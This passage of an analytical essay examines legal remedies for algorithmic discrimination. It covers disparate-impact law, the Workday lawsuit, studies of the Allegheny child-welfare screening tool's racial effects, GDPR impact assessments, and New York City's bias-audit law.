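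Most of the West Virginia plaintiffs belonged to the group in *Cleburne*, and they brought no equal protection claim. If they had, the state could have replied that it was controlling costs, which would probably have satisfied rational-basis review. Under *Cleburne*, some past success in the legislature can count against a group that asks for a court's protection, even though these plaintiffs' history of exclusion might have seemed to make them an obvious case for Ely's theory.

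### Disparate-impact law and private vendors

Statutes can reach further than the Constitution. In employment, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", as the Supreme Court put it in 1971. A plaintiff must identify a particular practice that causes a disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and necessary to the business. Even if the employer shows this, the plaintiff can win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

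Katyal thinks existing law is poorly designed for discrimination by private algorithms. In *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, Yunsieg Kim and Jacob Eisler dispute this view, which many scholars share, without singling her out. They think disparate-impact law works better for algorithms than for people. An employer may have thousands of managers who each make decisions in their own way, which helped defeat a huge class action against Wal-Mart in 2011. An algorithm applies one process to everyone, and a plaintiff with access to it can rerun it with altered inputs, measure the disparity and test an alternative.

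Kim and Eisler's argument depends heavily on the words "with access". They recognize this, and blame the shortage of successful lawsuits on missing information rather than on the law. In the Houston case, for example, SAS could in principle rerun its program at any time, but the teachers' expert could not reproduce a single score.

Federal enforcement has also weakened. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued a memo on whether disparate-impact liability under Title VII is constitutional. According to Kim and Eisler, the Trump administration indicated in the memo that it would no longer pursue such claims. A later administration could reverse that position. The memo doesn't repeal the statute, so private plaintiffs can still sue, but they have to find the evidence and pay for the case themselves. The Supreme Court may be a greater long-term threat to these claims.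 Kim and Eisler see its recent decisions on voting and university admissions as bad signs for laws aimed at discriminatory effects.

For Katyal's purposes, a clear advantage of statutes is that they can apply to private companies. In her two cases, the plaintiffs sued the public bodies that used the software rather than SAS or APS. In *Mobley v. Workday*, by contrast, a job applicant sued the vendor, alleging that its screening software, which many employers use, was biased against people over 40. In July 2024, a federal court in California let disparate-impact claims proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent.

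In May 2025 the same court preliminarily approved a nationwide collective action and called the software's recommendation system a "unified policy". These are the latest rulings in the case that Kim and Eisler report. Neither decided whether the software discriminates, but they show that a vendor can't always avoid a discrimination suit by leaving the final hiring decision to its customers.

### How often such cases reach a judge

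Yu and Hutson (2026), in *Visible to the Court*, give some idea of how unusual Katyal's cases are. They searched a government database for federal court opinions with the term "artificial intelligence" in the first ten pages, and kept 559 in which AI played a part in the dispute. They coded some by hand and used GPT-5 for the rest, checking samples of its work. Only 22 of the 559 were mainly about justice and equity, the category that includes discrimination and civil rights, compared with 135 about intellectual property.

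Another 217 concerned the use of AI in legal proceedings, often because people had submitted AI-generated documents. Of the remaining 342, companies were the defendants in 265 and government bodies in 24. Eight opinions with government defendants were about intellectual property, including a series of suits over whether an AI system can be an inventor. On these figures, lawsuits against the government over biased AI are very rare.

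The figures are weak evidence of how often such bias occurs, because people who don't know that a program judged them won't sue, and many suits settle before a judge writes an opinion. Yu and Hutson conclude that outcomes depend more on which harms existing statutes recognize than on where AI does harm.

Smith wrote about "algorithms" in the Houston opinion and never used the words "artificial intelligence", and the phrase doesn't appear in the first ten pages of Johnston's 2016 ruling either. The search for that phrase would therefore have missed both decisions on which Katyal relies, and probably other disputes over older statistical software that governments bought before anyone called it AI.

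## Evidence from deployed systems and impact assessments

Neither of the lawsuits Katyal describes established whether the software was biased. Researchers have looked for bias more directly in another of her examples, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which officials in the Pittsburgh area use when deciding whether to investigate a report of child neglect. The tool's scores fall more heavily on Black families, but most of the evidence suggests that officials' decisions became slightly more equal after they began using the tool.

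### What the Allegheny tool does

Someone who suspects that a child is being mistreated can call the county's hotline. Pennsylvania law requires an investigation if the caller alleges abuse, but the county can decide whether to investigate most reports of neglect. Hurley (2018) reported in *Can an Algorithm Tell When Kids Are in Danger?* that a call screener has at most an hour to recommend whether to send an investigator. A supervisor reviews the recommendation.

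The tool helps with this one choice. It uses more than 100 factors about each child, according to *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), a document from Allegheny County's Department of Human Services. These come from linked records that include earlier reports to the agency, jail bookings and publicly funded mental health care. The tool uses them to estimate the chance that a child will be placed in foster care within two years if the county investigates, and turns the estimate into a score from 1 to 20. Staff see only the highest score in the household.

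According to *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026), the county investigates by default if the score is above 17 and the household has a child of 16 or under, and a supervisor must approve any decision not to. When the score is lower, the screener usually decides. The investigators who visit the home don't see the score, and only a court can order a removal. Katyal overstates the tool's role when she writes that it determined "which families were in need of child welfare assistance".

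Katyal mentions the Allegheny Family Screening Tool just after noting that many government tools are "privately developed and proprietary", but it is a poor example of that. The county paid $500,000 to a university team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology to design the model, and $280,000 to the consulting firm Deloitte for the technology. Hurley wrote that the county owned the tool and that its workings were public, in a passage quoted in a 2018 MetaFilter discussion of the article. The ACLU's audit, *The Devil is in the Details*, is better evidence of openness, because the county gave the auditors the model's weights and data very similar to those used to train it.

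Private vendors have sold child-welfare tools too. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) reports that Los Angeles County and Illinois dropped theirs after brief trials because of high error rates and secrecy. By contrast, Allegheny County's undated web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, says that staff began using the county's tool in August 2016 and describes it as still in use.

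### The scores

County officials largely accept what Katyal says about the data. "All of the data on which the algorithm is based is biased," Dalton, one of the officials in charge of the tool, told Hurley, because Black children are "over-surveilled" and white children under-surveilled. The county left race out of the model because including it didn't improve accuracy. But Allegheny County DHS acknowledges that other predictors, such as criminal history, correlate with race, possibly because of institutional bias.

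The ACLU auditors found that the rules for the default investigation would label 33 percent of Black households and 20 percent of other households "high risk." Part of this difference comes from showing only one result per household. In the auditors' example, a hotline caller is worried about a five-year-old who scores 5, but the family gets the high-risk label because a 15-year-old sibling scores 18. The developers could have shown each child's score instead. The auditors consider this choice a policy decision that the developers treated as technical. Katyal makes a similar complaint about private contractors, although a public agency was in charge here.

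### The decisions

Cheng and colleagues compared the tool's scores with what the staff did. They asked what would have happened if the county had investigated every child with a score of 15 or more and nobody else. Just as they published, the county told them that their data contained errors, so they repeated the analysis in Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"*. The corrected shares of children selected for investigation were as follows.

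| | Black children | White children | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff before the tool, 2015–16 | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool, 2016–18 | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The last row supports Katyal's worry about automation, with two reservations. The county never let the tool decide alone. Also, staff saw wrong scores for some children until December 2017 because of a technical fault, while the researchers used corrected scores. In some cases where staff appeared to disagree with the tool, they may therefore never have seen the score the researchers used.

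The first two rows are more relevant to whether the county should have adopted the tool, and they barely differ. Rittenhouse and colleagues found a larger improvement using 79,725 neglect reports from 2010 to 2019. Before the tool, the county was 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving only white children. Afterwards, the gap shrank by 3.3 points to about 7.6, close to the 7.1 in the table, so the two studies differ mainly over how large the gap was beforehand. They also use different units, children in one and reports in the other, and the longer study starts five years earlier.

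Two of the three people who wrote the longer study, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, helped build the tool, but their results are mixed. The overall gap fell sharply in the tool's first year and then partly reopened. They also estimate that the tool cut the racial gap in removals from the home by 1.7 points, about half, but this is significant only at the 10 percent level in the comparison that best controls for other changes. Allegheny County's *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* reports a larger effect, an 83 percent cut in the investigation gap for the highest-risk reports. The 2026 article puts that cut at 65 percent.

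Although the tool was trained on biased records, it narrowed a racial gap, apparently because high scores triggered a default to investigate. Before the tool, screeners were more likely to investigate a Black family than a white family with the same high score. The default pushed them to investigate both. Cases in which the county declined to investigate and a child was removed within six months became 22 percent less common for white families and 11 percent less common for Black families, which suggests that screeners had been overlooking white children in particular.

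The county's rule is closer to Ely's idea of virtual representation than to Katyal's version, because it applied to everyone with a high score, including white families. It is only a partial remedy, because Black families still get high scores more often.

A randomized trial of a similar tool, also built by Vaithianathan's team, gives stronger evidence about cause and effect. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied 4,681 children reported to the authorities in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. The staff who chose which families to investigate could see a score from 1 to 20 for only about half of the households, selected at random. No score triggered an investigation by default.

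Children had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries when staff had the tool, although the county investigated about the same share of families with or without it. Staff with the tool also investigated fewer Black children with low scores, but this finding is fragile because only about 170 of the children (3.6 percent) were recorded as Black. Gaps in harm between racial and income groups halved, but the change wasn't statistically significant.

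The hospital records address a weakness in most of the other evidence. The Allegheny tool predicts removals, which the agency partly causes. The ACLU auditors point to a feedback loop in which the score influences who gets investigated, investigations lead to removals, and removals then count as proof that the score was right. Allegheny County DHS replies that a judge decides on removal after hearing lawyers for the parents, the child and the county. But the judge only hears about families whom the agency has brought to court. Emergency rooms treat injured children whether or not anyone has investigated their parents, so the trial's main result doesn't depend on the agency's judgment.

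Staff in these systems use their own judgment as well as the score. AP reported that Allegheny's staff disagreed with it about a third of the time. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they ignored middling scores, took note of very high and very low ones, and rarely changed a decision to match the score. The caseworkers thought the algorithm gave too much weight to a family's history and had too little information about its present situation.

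Much therefore depends on whether staff keep the power to disagree with the algorithm. West Virginia's Medicaid recipients lost money when officials stopped overriding the budget algorithm. Allegheny officials told Hurley in 2018 that they planned to give screeners less discretion, and Dalton dismissed what the screeners called clinical decision-making, saying, "I call it someone's opinion." Based on the figures in the table, removing that discretion altogether could more than double a county's racial gap.

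### A reviewer separate from the system

Katyal's remedy is to separate the AI system that makes a decision from whoever reviews it, as the Constitution separates legislatures from courts. The reviewer would look for disparate impacts. She says little about who would appoint her proposed quasi-judicial bodies or what evidence they could demand.

The European impact assessments that Katyal takes as a model come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). An organization must complete one before it handles personal data in a way likely to put people's rights at high risk. She writes that the organization's "controller" drafts the assessment and is "in the same position as a judge" because it is a separate entity from the organization processing the data.

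This misreads the GDPR. Article 4 defines the controller as whoever decides why and how personal data are processed, and the processor as whoever handles the data on the controller's behalf. The confusion may come from the fact that the two can be separate organizations. If the GDPR had applied in Houston, the school district would have been the controller and SAS, most likely, its processor. The district would then have assessed its own plan to rate teachers with SAS's software.

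Under Article 35, the controller carries out the assessment itself. It must consult its data protection officer, if it has one, and seek the views of the people affected where appropriate. The outside party is the supervisory authority, a public regulator that the GDPR requires to be independent. Under Article 36, the controller must consult the authority if the assessment shows that the risk would remain high without further safeguards. The authority can then give written advice, and it can ban the processing. The authority is much closer to Katyal's judge. But it normally hears of a project at this stage only if the controller has concluded that its own safeguards are inadequate, and a controller that wants to go ahead has a reason to conclude that they are adequate.

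The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, similarly requires public bodies and some private firms to conduct their own fundamental rights impact assessments before using high-risk systems. They must then notify a regulator of the results.

An assessment of this kind fits better with what Katyal proposed in her 2019 article *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, three years before the *Daedalus* essay. She argued there that people who look only to the state to deal with biased algorithms are "looking in the wrong place". Legislators were reluctant to act and much of the harm came from private companies, so she proposed tools that companies could use to regulate themselves: codes of conduct, impact statements and protection for whistleblowers. The *Daedalus* essay calls for an outside reviewer but borrows a procedure in which organizations review themselves.

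The later essay drops whistleblower protection, although someone inside a company may be the only person who knows a system is biased. The 2019 article quotes a lawyer in a case about job advertisements that employers could show only to men: "You don't know, as a Facebook user, what you're not seeing."

### Whether reviews work

Allegheny County voluntarily did much of what Katyal would require. It commissioned an ethical review before launch, then hired Stanford University to measure the tool's effects and a consulting firm to study how staff used it. The two evaluations cost $405,424, about a third of what the county spent on developing the first version. Allegheny County DHS credits them with improvements in the second version. According to Cheng and colleagues' summary, the Stanford evaluation found that the tool had reduced racial disparities in who was investigated but might have increased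 racial disparities in accuracy.

Some scores still stayed wrong for more than a year, even though researchers had tested the scores immediately before launch and county managers read monthly quality reports. Screeners may have caught some of these errors. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite an earlier study in which staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong.

An initial analysis by outside researchers, Cheng and colleagues, found the tool more accurate than the staff, by 51.0 to 46.5 percent. After the county corrected its data, Stapleton and colleagues found the staff slightly more accurate, by 50.4 to 48.4 percent, and concluded that they could no longer say which was better. An independent reviewer would also depend on the agency's records, and few agencies have been as willing as Allegheny to share them.

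New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, makes reviews compulsory for software that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring and promotion. Employers must have an independent auditor test the software for bias every year, and must publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The law is closer to Katyal's proposal than the GDPR is in two respects, since the reviewer comes from outside and looks specifically for disparate impact. But it doesn't require an employer to stop using software that does badly in the audit.

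Few employers seem to have published audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Each employer decides whether its software plays a large enough part in hiring to be covered by the law, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is exempt or has ignored the law.

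A regulator could ask companies about their compliance, but New York City's did not investigate thoroughly. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city's consumer protection agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.
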